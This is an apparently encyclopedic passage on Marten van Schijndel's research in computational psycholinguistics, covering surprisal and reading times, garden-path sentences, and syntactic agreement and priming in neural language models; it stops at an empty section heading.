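# Marten van Schijndel: career and research in computational psycholinguistics

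## Who is Marten van Schijndel, and what did the doctoral research find?

Marten van Schijndel is a computational linguist at Cornell University who studies how people process sentences word by word and how human reading compares with the predictions of language models. Researchers in this field, computational psycholinguistics, build computer models of language, use them to predict human behaviour (most often how long a reader spends on each word), and check the predictions against measurements. Van Schijndel directs a research group at Cornell, C.Psyd, which also uses psycholinguistic techniques to study neural networks.

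Van Schijndel earned a BA in linguistics from Western Washington University in 2009 and a PhD in linguistics from Ohio State University, where the doctoral work ran from 2011 to 2017. During a postdoctoral fellowship in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University (2017–2019), van Schijndel collaborated with Tal Linzen on garden-path sentences, which first invite one grammatical analysis and then force another. Ohio State's *Marten van Schijndel accepts job at Cornell* (2019) announced a tenure-track assistant professorship at Cornell from July 2019. The rank appears not to have changed since. CNY Corridor's *Marten van Schijndel*, a profile on the site of an academic network in central New York, still listed it as assistant professor in mid-2026, and C.Psyd's *Group Members* gives the same title.

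Luan Nguyen, van Schijndel and William Schuler won the best paper award at the 2012 COLING conference on computational linguistics for work on a grammar that tracks long-distance links between words. Schuler, a linguist at Ohio State, co-wrote most of the papers below. Van Schijndel received a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation in 2013 and co-organised the Workshop on Cognitive Modeling and Computational Linguistics (CMCL) from 2015 to 2018.

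### Surprisal, entropy and reading time

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The simplest kind, an n-gram model, estimates a word's probability from how often it followed the same few words in a large body of text. A 5-gram model, for example, uses the previous four words. A probabilistic grammar is a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases, each rule with its own probability. It calculates the next word's probability from all the sentence structures that fit the words so far. Van Schijndel's doctoral research used these two kinds of model. The later work used neural language models, which include recurrent networks and transformers. Recurrent networks read one word at a time and keep a running memory, while transformers access earlier words directly.

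Surprisal turns a probability into a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A word with a probability of 1/8 in its context has a surprisal of 3 bits, a word with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word that is certain has 0 bits. According to surprisal theory, the time it takes to read a word rises in direct proportion to its surprisal.

Entropy measures the uncertainty before the word arrives. It is the average surprisal over all possible continuations, each weighted by its probability:

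H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

Four equally likely continuations give an entropy of 2 bits. If one continuation is nearly certain, the entropy is close to zero.

Researchers measure reading time in two main ways. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals one word and hides the previous one, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera follows the eye, which moves in jumps called saccades and often skips several words at once, so researchers define reading time in more than one way. If a reader fixates word 4, then word 6, then word 3, then word 7, the first-pass duration for word 6 is the time spent on it before the eye leaves. The go-past duration runs until the eye reaches word 7, so it also includes the time spent on word 3.

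### Do readers ignore what they know about verbs?

Van Schijndel's dissertation, *The Influence of Syntactic Frequencies on Human Sentence Processing* (2017), first deals with a set of experiments in which readers seemed to ignore how often a verb appears in different structures. In 2003, the psychologists Pickering and Traxler compared sentences such as "That's the plane that the pilot landed behind in the fog" with the same sentence about a truck. In both, the pilot lands behind something, but readers of the truck version slowed down after "landed", as though they had briefly considered a pilot landing a truck. Readers who relied on the verb's most frequent structure should not have slowed down there. When 90 people wrote sentences with the test verbs, "landed" took a prepositional phrase ("landed in the field") 40% of the time and a direct object ("landed the plane") only 25%. Pickering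 and Traxler concluded that readers link the displaced noun to the first verb they meet, regardless of which structure is most common for that verb.

In 2014 van Schijndel, Schuler and Culicover, in *Frequency effects in the processing of unbounded dependencies*, pointed out that the verb's preference is only one of the frequencies at work. They took *Wall Street Journal* text, annotated it with the grammar from the COLING paper, and counted how often each structure occurs when a noun is missing from its usual place in a verb phrase. The structure with the gap right by the verb had a probability of 0.17. The structure with the gap inside a following prepositional phrase had a probability of 0.01. Multiplying by the verb's own preference, and correcting for the fact that transitive verbs are 2.6 times as common as intransitive ones, gives a score for each reading:

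direct object ("landed the truck"): 0.17 × 0.25 / 2.6 = 0.016

prepositional phrase ("landed behind the truck"): 0.01 × 0.40 / 1 = 0.004

So a reader who makes full use of the verb's preference should still favour the wrong analysis by about four to one. For the two analyses to be equally likely, a verb would have to take a prepositional phrase 6.5 times for every direct object, a bias of 87%. Even "searched", one of the most biased verbs in the experiment, took a prepositional phrase only 75% of the time and a direct object 15%. For a verb like "erupt", which never takes an object, the same calculation gives the wrong analysis a probability of zero, and in other experiments readers had not tried to attach the displaced noun to such verbs.

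This reanalysis tested no new readers, and its conclusion is limited. Van Schijndel and colleagues claimed that a body of evidence no longer supports theories in which readers consult verb preferences only at a second stage, not that they had refuted those theories. One could object that a financial newspaper is a poor guide to the English that people have in their heads. They replied that the verb preferences came from ordinary writers, and that a parser (a program that works out sentence structure) trained on the same annotated text had done well on other genres. They also made a prediction that they could not check against existing experiments. In sentences like "The teacher helped immediately the confused student", a verb that takes an object about 87% of the time should slow readers at the adverb, whereas less biased verbs slow them at the noun.

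Psycholinguists often control for frequency by asking volunteers to complete sentences. In a September talk, *frequencies that matter in sentence processing*, van Schijndel (2015) argued that such completions are not a sufficient control.

### Words that the eye skips

The second argument concerns surprisal itself. Take "The red apple that the girl ate", and suppose that the eye jumps from "red" straight to "girl". The usual calculation asks how probable "girl" was after "the". It takes "apple that the" for granted as context, but nowhere does it count the cost of those three words, though the reader has to deal with them somehow. The correction is to add up surprisal over everything from the word after the last fixation (at position fₜ₋₁) to the word now under the eye (at position fₜ):

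cumulative surprisal = Σ −log₂ P(wᵢ | preceding words), for i from fₜ₋₁ + 1 to fₜ

If the skipped words carry 2 bits in total and the fixated word carries 3, the usual measure gives 3 bits and the corrected one gives 5. The sum is the same whether readers glimpse the skipped words at the edge of vision, infer them, or go back for them later.

Van Schijndel and Schuler (2016), in *Addressing surprisal deficiencies in reading time models*, tested the correction on eye-tracking data from 43 people reading short sentences from self-published online novels. They used half of the sentences for exploratory analysis and the other half for significance tests. Adding ordinary 5-gram surprisal raised the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a statistical model fits the data, from −12,702 to −12,689. Adding the corrected version raised it to −12,683, and once the corrected version was in the model,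 the ordinary version did not improve the fit.

Summing grammar-based surprisal over the skipped region, however, brought no improvement, either in these data or in an older collection of newspaper reading data. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because readers who process the skipped words should also have to fit them into a sentence structure. Two papers from 2013 had seemed to show a benefit from summing, but they used weaker controls for word sequences, and the summed grammar measure had probably picked up word-sequence information that those controls missed. Van Schijndel and Schuler took the lack of improvement as a reason to doubt whether grammar-based surprisal, as usually formulated, captures the time readers take to process syntax.

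### Does hierarchical structure matter at all?

That doubt bears on an older dispute about whether people, while reading, use the hierarchical structure that linguists describe in sentences, with phrases nested inside phrases. In 2011, Stefan Frank and Rens Bod reported that a model based only on sequences of word classes predicted reading times, and that adding a hierarchical grammar did not improve the predictions. Victoria Fossum and Roger Levy replied a year later that with better n-gram controls, the grammar did as well as the sequence model.

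In *Hierarchic syntax improves reading time prediction*, van Schijndel and Schuler (2015) tested grammar-based surprisal against a stronger baseline. They used the Dundee corpus, which contains eye-tracking records of 10 people reading 2,388 sentences from the newspaper *The Independent* (58,439 words and 194,882 first-pass durations, according to their conference talk). The baseline already included word length, position in the sentence, the length of the eye's jump, whether the reader had fixated the previous word, and both ordinary and corrected 5-gram surprisal, estimated from 2.96 billion words of news text. Any further improvement from grammar-based surprisal would therefore be hard to attribute to poor word counts.

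It improved the fit for first-pass durations, raising the log-likelihood from −1,212,260 to −1,212,253, and go-past durations showed the same gain of 7 points (p < 0.01 for both). The effect is small, but the two 5-gram measures together had gained only 12 points in a separate comparison. With surprisal from two grammars in the model, an increase of one standard deviation in either went with roughly 4 to 5 milliseconds more first-pass time, compared with about 26 milliseconds for word length. One grammar tracks long-distance links and the other discards them, and each improved the fit when the other was already present. Van Schijndel and Schuler took this as a sign that long-distance structure affects reading too, though they noted that errors in the automatic annotation of the long-distance grammar might explain part of what the other grammar added.

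The 2016 study weakens the result. With the same kind of baseline, grammar-based surprisal did not predict the reading times of the 43 people who read sentences from novels. It became significant only after van Schijndel and Schuler removed the n-gram measures. They offered two explanations. Grammar may help only where the word counts are too weak, or the sentences, which the corpus builders had chosen for their brevity, may contain too little syntax for a grammar to matter. The studies do not settle which is right. At that stage, the reading-time evidence for hierarchy therefore depended on one corpus with ten readers.

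Another difficulty was that each such finding gave experimenters one more factor to control for. Van Schijndel, Brian Murphy and Schuler looked for a measure that would avoid this problem and tried magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Three people listened to a chapter of *Heart of Darkness*. Synchrony between sensors was different for words in a main clause than for words in a clause embedded inside another (p = 0.00002), and neither word frequency nor grammar-based surprisal had a reliable effect. The result is suggestive at best because there were only three listeners.

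### Words that the reader has not reached

People also slow down before a difficult word. Bernhard Angele and colleagues found in 2015 that the predictability of the next word affects reading time even when a mask hides that word, so glimpsing it early cannot fully explain the slowdown. They suspected that readers may slow down when they are uncertain because many continuations are possible. Entropy is the natural measure of this uncertainty, but computing it with a grammar takes a great deal of computation because the parser has to try every word in its vocabulary as a possible continuation at every position in the text.

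Van Schijndel and Schuler (2017), in *Approximations of Predictive Entropy Correlate with Reading Times*, proposed a shortcut for estimating entropy. Because entropy is the average surprisal of the next word, the surprisal of the word that actually follows is one sample from the distribution being averaged. A single sample is a poor estimate, but over hundreds of thousands of readings, likely words appear often and unlikely ones seldom, so the samples together should approximate the entropy.

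They tested this on self-paced reading times from 181 native speakers of English, who read ten stories totalling 485 sentences, and kept 512,469 of the measurements for the final tests. Entropy over the next grammatical category predicted slower reading, by about 4.5 milliseconds for each standard deviation. Entropy over the next word, computed by a parser with a small vocabulary, did not predict reading times. The surprisal of the next word did predict slower reading, by about 4.5 milliseconds when estimated with a 5-gram model. Estimates from a fine-grained grammar predicted a further 4.1 milliseconds, which suggests that readers anticipate structure as well as words.

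Upcoming surprisal is only a partial stand-in for entropy, since entropy over grammatical categories still predicted reading times when the model included both kinds of upcoming surprisal. It is also unclear how far ahead the effect reaches. In *The statistics of the unseen influence reading times* (2017), a talk at Johns Hopkins, van Schijndel reported that upcoming surprisal worked best over two words in eye tracking and over one in self-paced reading. This may be because readers can glimpse the next word in eye tracking but not in self-paced reading.

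Later work has kept the idea that readers anticipate upcoming words but questioned the use of ordinary entropy to measure this. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) compared ordinary entropy with a variant, Rényi entropy with its parameter set to 1/2, and found that the variant consistently predicted reading times better. This variant gives more weight to unlikely words, so readers may be responding more to the number of plausible continuations than to the expected surprisal.

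### Learning long-distance links from word order

In the last part of the dissertation, van Schijndel asks where knowledge of syntax could come from. The test case is the filler-gap dependency, a link between a displaced phrase and the place where it is understood. In "That's the ball John kicked", an example from van Schijndel and Elsner's 2014 slides, "the ball" is what John kicked, but it comes before the verb. Any number of words can come between the two ("the ball Mary said John kicked"), and linguists usually treat such links as a hallmark of hierarchical grammar. Yet infants begin to understand them at around 15 months, well before some constructions that look simpler.

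Van Schijndel and Elsner (2014), in *Bootstrapping into Filler-Gap*, wrote a program that learns filler-gap constructions without hierarchical structure. It places the last verb of a sentence at position 0 and numbers the other words outwards, negative before the verb and positive after it. The subject and the object each have two bell curves over these positions, one for the usual place and a much wider one, initially very improbable, for unusual places. Each role can go to only one noun, and there is a heavy penalty for leaving a noun without a role. In "the ball John kicked", "John" is the best candidate for subject and no noun follows the verb, so "the ball" becomes the object. The program labels every sentence, shifts its curves to match the labels, and repeats until the curves settle, usually after about four rounds.

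Its training text was transcripts of speech addressed to two children, Eve and Adam. The scores below combine precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Sentences | Eve, before and after training | Adam, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| All filler-gap sentences | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.52, 0.58 |
| Displaced subject ("Who ate the pie?") | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.73 |
| Displaced object ("What did the boy eat?") | 0.33, 0.48 | 0.30, 0.46 |
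| Relative clauses with a wh-word | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.42, 0.63 |
| Relative clauses with "that" | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The order of difficulty resembles that of children, who understand displaced subjects before they reliably understand displaced objects, at about 20 months, and who find wh-relatives easier than those with "that". The program also makes a known childhood error at first. At 21 months, children take "John and Mary gorped", which uses an invented verb, to mean that John gorped Mary. By 25 months they no longer do, and the program can also avoid the mistake after training.

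However, much of the child-like pattern comes from the starting assumptions. The program can already tell nouns from verbs, expects subjects before the verb and objects after it, and has a built-in rule of one noun per role, which produces the "gorped" error. It already scored well on displaced subjects before any training. It mainly learns from the data to allow for objects before the verb, and it does so imperfectly, with scores below 0.5. In the dissertation, van Schijndel therefore calls it a proof of concept. *Some thoughts on van Schijndel & Elsner 2014* (2016), a post on a reading-group blog, welcomed the attempt to see how far such a naive picture of language can go, but objected that a child of 25 months very probably knows far more syntax than the program.

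The later *Mind the Gap* proposes that children first learn which verbs require an object, and then learn about displacement from sentences in which the expected object is missing. Van Schijndel and Elsner's program, by contrast, has no information about individual verbs. Researchers still disagree about whether children can learn these dependencies from the speech they hear or need innate grammatical knowledge. In *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the difficulty of measuring the relevant input at scale, and they have begun detecting filler-gap dependencies automatically in transcripts of speech to children.

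## Can word prediction explain why some sentences are hard to read?

Van Schijndel's doctoral research tested surprisal on stories and newspapers, where most sentences are easy and the effects amount to a few milliseconds. Garden-path sentences are a harder test. An example from his papers with Linzen begins: "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset with her." Most readers first assume that the girl phoned the instructor, but "was" needs a subject, and "the instructor" is the only candidate. They read "was very upset" more slowly than they do when there is a comma after "phoned". Psycholinguists call this difference in reading time the garden-path effect.

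There are two main explanations. In two-stage theories, readers keep only one analysis of the sentence, or a few, and discard the rest. When "was" rules out what they kept, they have to rebuild an analysis they discarded, which takes time. In the single-stage account, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, readers keep every analysis and give each a probability. The word "was" fits only an improbable analysis, so it is improbable too, and readers slow down as they would at any other improbable word.

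The single-stage account is simpler, because predictability affects reading everywhere and the theory needs no special repair process. It also makes a stricter prediction. If each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time in every sentence, researchers should be able to calculate the size of the garden-path effect from the slowdown per bit in ordinary sentences.

### The first test

Van Schijndel and Linzen tested this prediction with six language models in *Modeling garden path effects without explicit hierarchical syntax* (2018). Three used probabilistic grammars learned from annotated *Wall Street Journal* text. The other three were recurrent networks trained on plain text, the largest on 90 million words of Wikipedia. The reading times came from a 2003 experiment by Dan Grodner and colleagues with 53 participants, and the rate of 3.75 milliseconds per bit came from an earlier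 study of ordinary reading.

All six models predicted a slowdown in the right place, but it was too small. For sentences with a missing comma, like the one about the instructor, they predicted a slowdown of 4 to 10 milliseconds, but readers slowed by 64. For sentences with a missing "that" ("The employees understood the contract would be changed"), they predicted 2 to 7 milliseconds, but readers slowed by 17. The best network and the best grammar made almost the same predictions. This bears on the older dispute about hierarchy, since a network without a built-in grammar can evidently learn enough syntax from plain text to predict some slowdown in these sentences.

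The rate used to convert word predictability into reading time was a weak point because it came from different readers and texts. People may read more slowly in an experiment full of difficult sentences. A higher rate could have made the predicted slowdown match the observed one for sentences missing "that", but probably not for those missing a comma.

### The 2021 study

In *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (2021), van Schijndel and Linzen removed this weakness by estimating the rate from the same participants. The data came from two online self-paced reading experiments by Grusha Prasad and Linzen, with 224 and 73 people. Prasad and Linzen had mixed the garden-path sentences with fillers, ordinary sentences without the ambiguity under study. Van Schijndel and Linzen measured how much reading time rose with surprisal in the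 fillers, controlling for factors such as word length and frequency, and applied that rate to the garden-path sentences.

In self-paced reading, the effect of a surprising word tends to show up late, on the words that follow it. For the network trained on Wikipedia, the extra time on word i was:

extra time (ms) = 1.10 × Sᵢ₋₁ + 0.37 × Sᵢ₋₂ + 0.39 × Sᵢ₋₃

Here Sᵢ₋₁ is the surprisal of the previous word in bits, Sᵢ₋₂ that of the word before it, and so on. A word's surprisal had no reliable effect on its own reading time. If "was" has 10 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous sentence than in the version with a comma, the formula predicts 11 extra milliseconds on "very", 3.7 on "upset" and 3.9 on the word after that, a total slowdown of about 2 milliseconds per bit.

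A second recurrent network learned from soap-opera dialogue, whose sentences average nine words, compared with 27 in Wikipedia. A network trained on many complicated sentences might predict garden-path sentences better than most people do.

The study added a third sentence type, the reduced relative. In the example below, the soldiers are the ones who received the warning. The observed slowdowns are averages over the three words where the ambiguity ends.

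| Missing words or punctuation | Example | Observed slowdown | Gap between prediction and observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | "The employees understood the contract would be changed" | 15 ms | small |
| "who were" | "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid" | 22 ms | moderate |
| comma | "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset" | 28 ms | very large |

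Both networks predicted a slowdown for all three types, but each predicted slowdown was significantly smaller than the one observed. They also got the order wrong, because surprisal was slightly lower for the missing comma than for the missing "that", although the missing comma slowed readers more. A different exchange rate between surprisal and reading time would not correct the order, since any single rate predicts a larger slowdown for higher surprisal.

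Van Schijndel and Linzen checked whether the networks themselves were at fault. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 28 milliseconds requires a difference of 14 bits, so the word would have to be about 16,000 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence. The networks could produce probabilities that low, since they regularly assigned more than 18 bits of surprisal to words in the filler sentences. Their predictions also reflected the ambiguity. The Wikipedia network predicted a verb next when the comma was present, but a preposition or punctuation when it was absent, as a misled reader would.

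The word-by-word pattern gave another reason to doubt a purely predictive account. For the missing "that" and the reduced relatives, the predicted slowdown rose and fell over the three words roughly as the human one did, but was smaller. For the missing comma, both networks predicted faster reading of the first word in the ambiguous version, where people slowed down considerably. Van Schijndel and Linzen concluded that readers probably repair or reprocess sentences as well as predict words. They conceded that another language model might match the human pattern.

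Their evidence on the order of difficulty was also weaker than it looked, because different people had read the reduced relatives and the samples were too small to rank the three types reliably. Their evidence that surprisal underestimates the difficulty was stronger. In 2021 Wilcox and Vani, working with Levy, one of the theory's originators, reported a similar underestimate for other constructions and with a different reading task.

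### Giving syntax more weight

One possible remedy is to keep the single-stage account but change the probabilities. Unlike a language model, which only has to predict words, a reader has to understand the sentence, so readers may be more sensitive to unexpected structure than to unexpected vocabulary. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) separated the two by training recurrent networks to predict the next word and also to give each word a supertag, a label that records how the word combines with its neighbours. For example, "gathered" gets one label in "The squirrels gathered near the tree" and another in "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", where it has an object.

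The networks' expectation for the next label follows from their expectations for the next word:

P(label) = Σ P(word) × P(label | word)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Syntactic surprisal is the surprisal of the label the next word turns out to have, adjusted for cases where the label is still uncertain. A rare noun in a normal position has high ordinary surprisal but low syntactic surprisal. The verb "trying" in "girls trying to save up" has high values for both.

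Arehalli and colleagues then estimated separately how many milliseconds each kind of surprisal slows reading, again from filler sentences. At the disambiguating word, replacing ordinary surprisal with syntactic surprisal raised the predicted garden-path effect by 2.9 milliseconds for reduced relatives and by about 1.5 for the other two types. Using both together added less than a millisecond. Language models therefore seem to give syntax too little weight, but after correcting for this, the predicted effects were still about ten times too small.

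### Two thousand readers

The human data in that study came from a much larger experiment, which Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. They had 2,000 people read all three types of garden-path sentence, along with several other difficult constructions. They could compare the three types directly because all three used the same disambiguating words, as in "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" and "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm".

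The slowdowns were far larger than in the 2021 data, and the ranking differed, with reduced relatives now the hardest. On the word after the disambiguating one, readers slowed by 202 milliseconds for reduced relatives, 150 for the missing comma and 64 for the missing "that". For reduced relatives, a recurrent network predicted 6.6 milliseconds and GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, predicted 7.1. The observed effect was about 30 times the prediction for reduced relatives and ten times the prediction for the missing "that". Neither model's predictions differed reliably between the three types, although readers' slowdowns clearly did.

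Huang and colleagues suspect that the effects were so large because each person read only four sentences of any one kind. Readers adapt to a structure as they encounter it repeatedly. Van Schijndel and Linzen had built this adaptation into a language model in another 2018 paper, *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*. Their recurrent network computed the surprisal of each word in a sentence, then updated its weights on that sentence, as in training, before moving on to the next. Surprisal from the adapting network predicted human reading times better than surprisal from the same network with fixed weights. In sentences from psycholinguistic experiments, the network adapted to recurring structures as well as recurring words.

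Two results from the benchmark complicate the idea that readers spend the extra time that surprisal doesn't predict rebuilding the sentence. First, surprisal also underpredicted the slowdown for plain agreement errors such as "the doctors stops" by a factor of seven, though these have no correct analysis to rebuild. Second, many readers seem never to have reached the right analysis of the garden-path sentences. When a question depended on that analysis ("Did the girl feed the lamb?"), readers answered correctly 44% of the time for reduced relatives and 37% for sentences with a missing comma.

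### First reading and rereading

Self-paced reading gives one reading time per word and does not let people look back. Eye tracking can separate the first encounter with a word from what the reader does afterward. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people reading the benchmark sentences. William Timkey, a former student of van Schijndel's, led the study. The predictions came from 409 sets of surprisal estimates, including 125 from recurrent networks that van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen had trained in 2019. The rest came from transformers and several other designs, some with explicit grammar or a deliberately imperfect memory.

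Timkey and colleagues split the data by where readers looked after first reading a word. Forward reading time covers the cases in which the reader moved on to the right. In the other cases, the reader jumped back to earlier text (a regression), and the go-past time includes the rereading. The table shows the average differences from the unambiguous versions for the three types of garden-path sentence.

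| Measure | Place | Observed effect | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | disambiguating word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Forward reading time | next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of regressions | disambiguating word | 92% higher | 8% higher |
| Rate of regressions | next word | 102% higher | 21% higher |
| Go-past time after a regression | disambiguating word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
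| Go-past time after a regression | next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers kept moving forward, surprisal explained nearly all of the garden-path effect. The exception was in reduced relatives, where readers slowed by 33 milliseconds on the word after the disambiguating word, while GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 11. When readers went back to earlier words, surprisal explained very little of the effect. Larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, so better word prediction seems unlikely to account for the rest.

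Timkey and colleagues tested whether each extra bit of surprisal adds more reading time when surprisal is already high, which would make a straight line underestimate the difficulty of very unexpected words. They compared filler words and garden-path words that both had 12 to 15 bits of surprisal. The average go-past time on the next word was 802 milliseconds after the filler words and 1,840 milliseconds after the garden-path words. So no curve that depends only on these surprisal values can fit both kinds of sentence.

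These results suggest that the extra difficulty arises only some of the time. The reader sometimes takes in the unexpected word and carries on, with a slowdown that surprisal predicts, but at other times something goes wrong and the reader goes back. Timkey and colleagues think that surprisal may reflect the effort of recognising a word or successfully fitting it into the sentence, while rereading reflects failures to fit it in. They cannot yet say what causes these failures. Their estimates for forward reading are also imprecise (the 17 milliseconds could be anything from 6 to 27), so the good fit there is only approximate.

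### Could a different language model close the gap?

Surprisal theory concerns the probabilities in a reader's mind, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers use language models to estimate them. A failed prediction could therefore mean that the theory is wrong or that the model's probabilities differ from the reader's. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) pursued the second possibility by adjusting the models in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*.

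They took three sizes of GPT-2 and continued training them on the garden-path sentences and reading times from the benchmark. At each step, the procedure estimated the slowdown per bit of surprisal from words outside the disambiguating region, used it to predict the reading time of every word, and changed the model's weights to reduce the error. An added term in the training objective kept the slowdown per bit close to its original value. Without this term, training could reduce the error by making ordinary words less surprising, which raised the estimated slowdown per bit and inflated the predictions for the difficult words.

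For each test, Yoshida and colleagues held out one sentence pair of each type and removed from training any pair that shared its ambiguous verb or disambiguating words. The adjusted models captured the human slowdowns on the held-out sentences. They also predicted reading times in ordinary text better than before and kept their general language abilities. Models trained on only one type of garden path also captured the difficulty of the others, so they had learned more than a list of specific sentences. The method did not work for difficulties that researchers usually attribute to memory limits.

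This undercuts the claim that no language model could explain garden-path effects through surprisal. It also led Yoshida and colleagues to ask what evidence could falsify surprisal theory if suitable probabilities can account for results that seemed to refute it. Van Schijndel and Linzen had seen this problem in 2021. They imagined a network that detects each type of garden path and lowers the probability of the next words by exactly enough to fit the data. To avoid this circularity, they recommended choosing language models by independent criteria, such as how well the models predict text.

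The adjusted models are less contrived than that imaginary network, since they generalise to new sentences and new constructions. But they were trained partly on human reading times, so their success shows only that suitable probabilities exist, and readers may not have them. Eye movements could provide a stricter test. Yoshida and colleagues fitted self-paced reading times, which combine every source of delay in one number. In Timkey and colleagues' data, unadjusted models already came close to the small slowdown in forward reading. A model with surprisal high enough to produce the full self-paced effect might well predict too much slowing there, and it would still have to explain why readers only sometimes go back.

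## What grammar do neural language models learn from text?

The neural language models in the garden-path studies learned from plain text, mostly without labels for clauses, subjects or other grammatical categories. Much of van Schijndel's work since 2018 has examined how much grammar models can learn this way. Researchers usually test this with two sentences that differ in one word, checking whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. For example, "The author laughs" should be more probable than "The author laugh".

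### How much text would be enough?

In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019), van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen tested whether larger networks and more text would remove the remaining errors. They trained 125 recurrent networks, combining five sizes (100 to 1,600 units per layer) with five amounts of Wikipedia text (2 to 80 million words) and five samples of each amount. The networks did very well when the verb was next to its subject and much worse in other constructions.

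| Construction | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verb next to its subject | "The author has books" | over 99% with at least 10 million words |
| Object relative clause with "that" | "The movie that the guards like has drama" | up to about 80% |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "The movies the security guard has are good" | about 70% |
| Reflexive pronoun after a relative clause | "The manager that the architects like doubted himself" | 61% to 76% |

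Networks with more than 400 units per layer did no better, and there was no evidence of overall improvement when the training text grew from 40 to 80 million words. The networks also did poorly on "The authors laugh and have books", although no other noun comes between the subject and the second verb. They did better on a longer version, "The authors know many different languages and have books", so they had apparently not learned a rule that applies to phrases of any length.

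Two early transformers, OpenAI's GPT (trained on 1 billion words) and Google's BERT (3.3 billion), did no better than the recurrent networks in seven of ten agreement tests. The comparison put BERT at a disadvantage, because it normally uses the words on both sides of a missing word but here had only the ones before it. BERT had done much better in an earlier test that gave it both sides.

To estimate how much text human accuracy would take, van Schijndel and colleagues measured how far errors fell when the text doubled from 20 to 40 million words. They assumed that each further doubling would remove the same fraction r of the remaining errors:

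error after k more doublings = current error × (1 − r)ᵏ

If r, the share of errors removed by each doubling of the text, is 10%, halving the errors takes nearly 100 times as much text. By this method, models would need more than 10 billion words to reach human accuracy on any construction where they still fall short, and trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy on most of them. The projections are very sensitive to the assumed rate. For the short sentence about the authors, the improvement from 20 to 40 million words gives a projection of about 10³² words for human accuracy, while the improvement over the next doubling gives 10²².

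Ten billion words soon became a practical amount of training text. RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, was trained on about 30 billion words, and Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on more than 15 trillion words and word pieces. The leading models of 2026 write long texts with hardly any agreement errors, so more text and larger models have improved syntax much more than the 2019 results suggested they would. The point that these models learn inefficiently has held up better, since a child who heard 20,000 words a day would need almost 1,400 years to hear 10 billion. Van Schijndel and colleagues concluded that to learn syntax from as much language as a person encounters, networks may need built-in syntactic structure or explicit training in syntax.

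### Priming as a probe

Accuracy scores do not reveal whether a network treats related structures as related. For this, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models*, borrowed a method from psycholinguistics. People who have read sentences like "The boy threw the ball to the dog" come to expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" more than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". This is syntactic priming. To imitate it, Prasad and colleagues used the adaptation procedure from the reading studies, which updates a network's weights on new sentences. They measured the surprisal of sentences with structure Y, adapted the network to a few sentences with structure X, and measured Y again:

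priming of Y by X = surprisal of Y before − surprisal of Y after

If learning one structure lowers a network's surprisal at another, the network must represent the two in partly the same way. Surprisal can fall further for structures that were unexpected to begin with, so Prasad and colleagues subtracted the part of the drop that the starting surprisal predicted.

They applied this to 75 of the 125 networks, using five types of relative clause and two types of sentence that joined verbs with "and". The networks adapted to 20 sentences at a time and were then tested on 50 others. The two sets shared only function words, such as "that" and "by", and some modifiers. Each structure primed itself most strongly. Relative clauses also primed other relative clauses more than they primed sentences with "and", and the effect was stronger between types that shared a feature, such as the passive. For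 instance, "the conspiracy the employee welcomed" was closer to "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" than to "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee". Prasad and colleagues concluded that the networks organise relative clauses into nested groups, much as a linguist would.

Their checks weaken the evidence for the broadest grouping. Networks with no training before the 20 sentences grouped relative clauses together just as strongly as trained networks did, probably because none of those sentences contained "and". Training strengthened the narrower groupings, but training on 20 million words strengthened them less than training on 2 million. Networks that treated object relatives as more like other relatives were no better at agreement.

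Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, then showed that models without syntax could pass the same test. One was an n-gram model that used at most four words at a time. For the other, they adapted van Schijndel's trained networks to sentences with the words in random order. In both cases, six of the seven structures primed themselves more than they primed the others. The effects were smaller than in the original study, but Prasad and colleagues had not specified how large an effect would count as evidence of syntax.

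Better controls have since given the method some support. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) controlled for shared words and similar meanings and still found some priming in most models for most constructions. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) objected that priming does not carry over naturally to language models, which have no concept of time. Retraining a network only loosely imitates a person reading one sentence after another, but it can still measure overlap between structures inside the network, whether or not people adapt in the same way.

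### Displaced phrases and the limits on them

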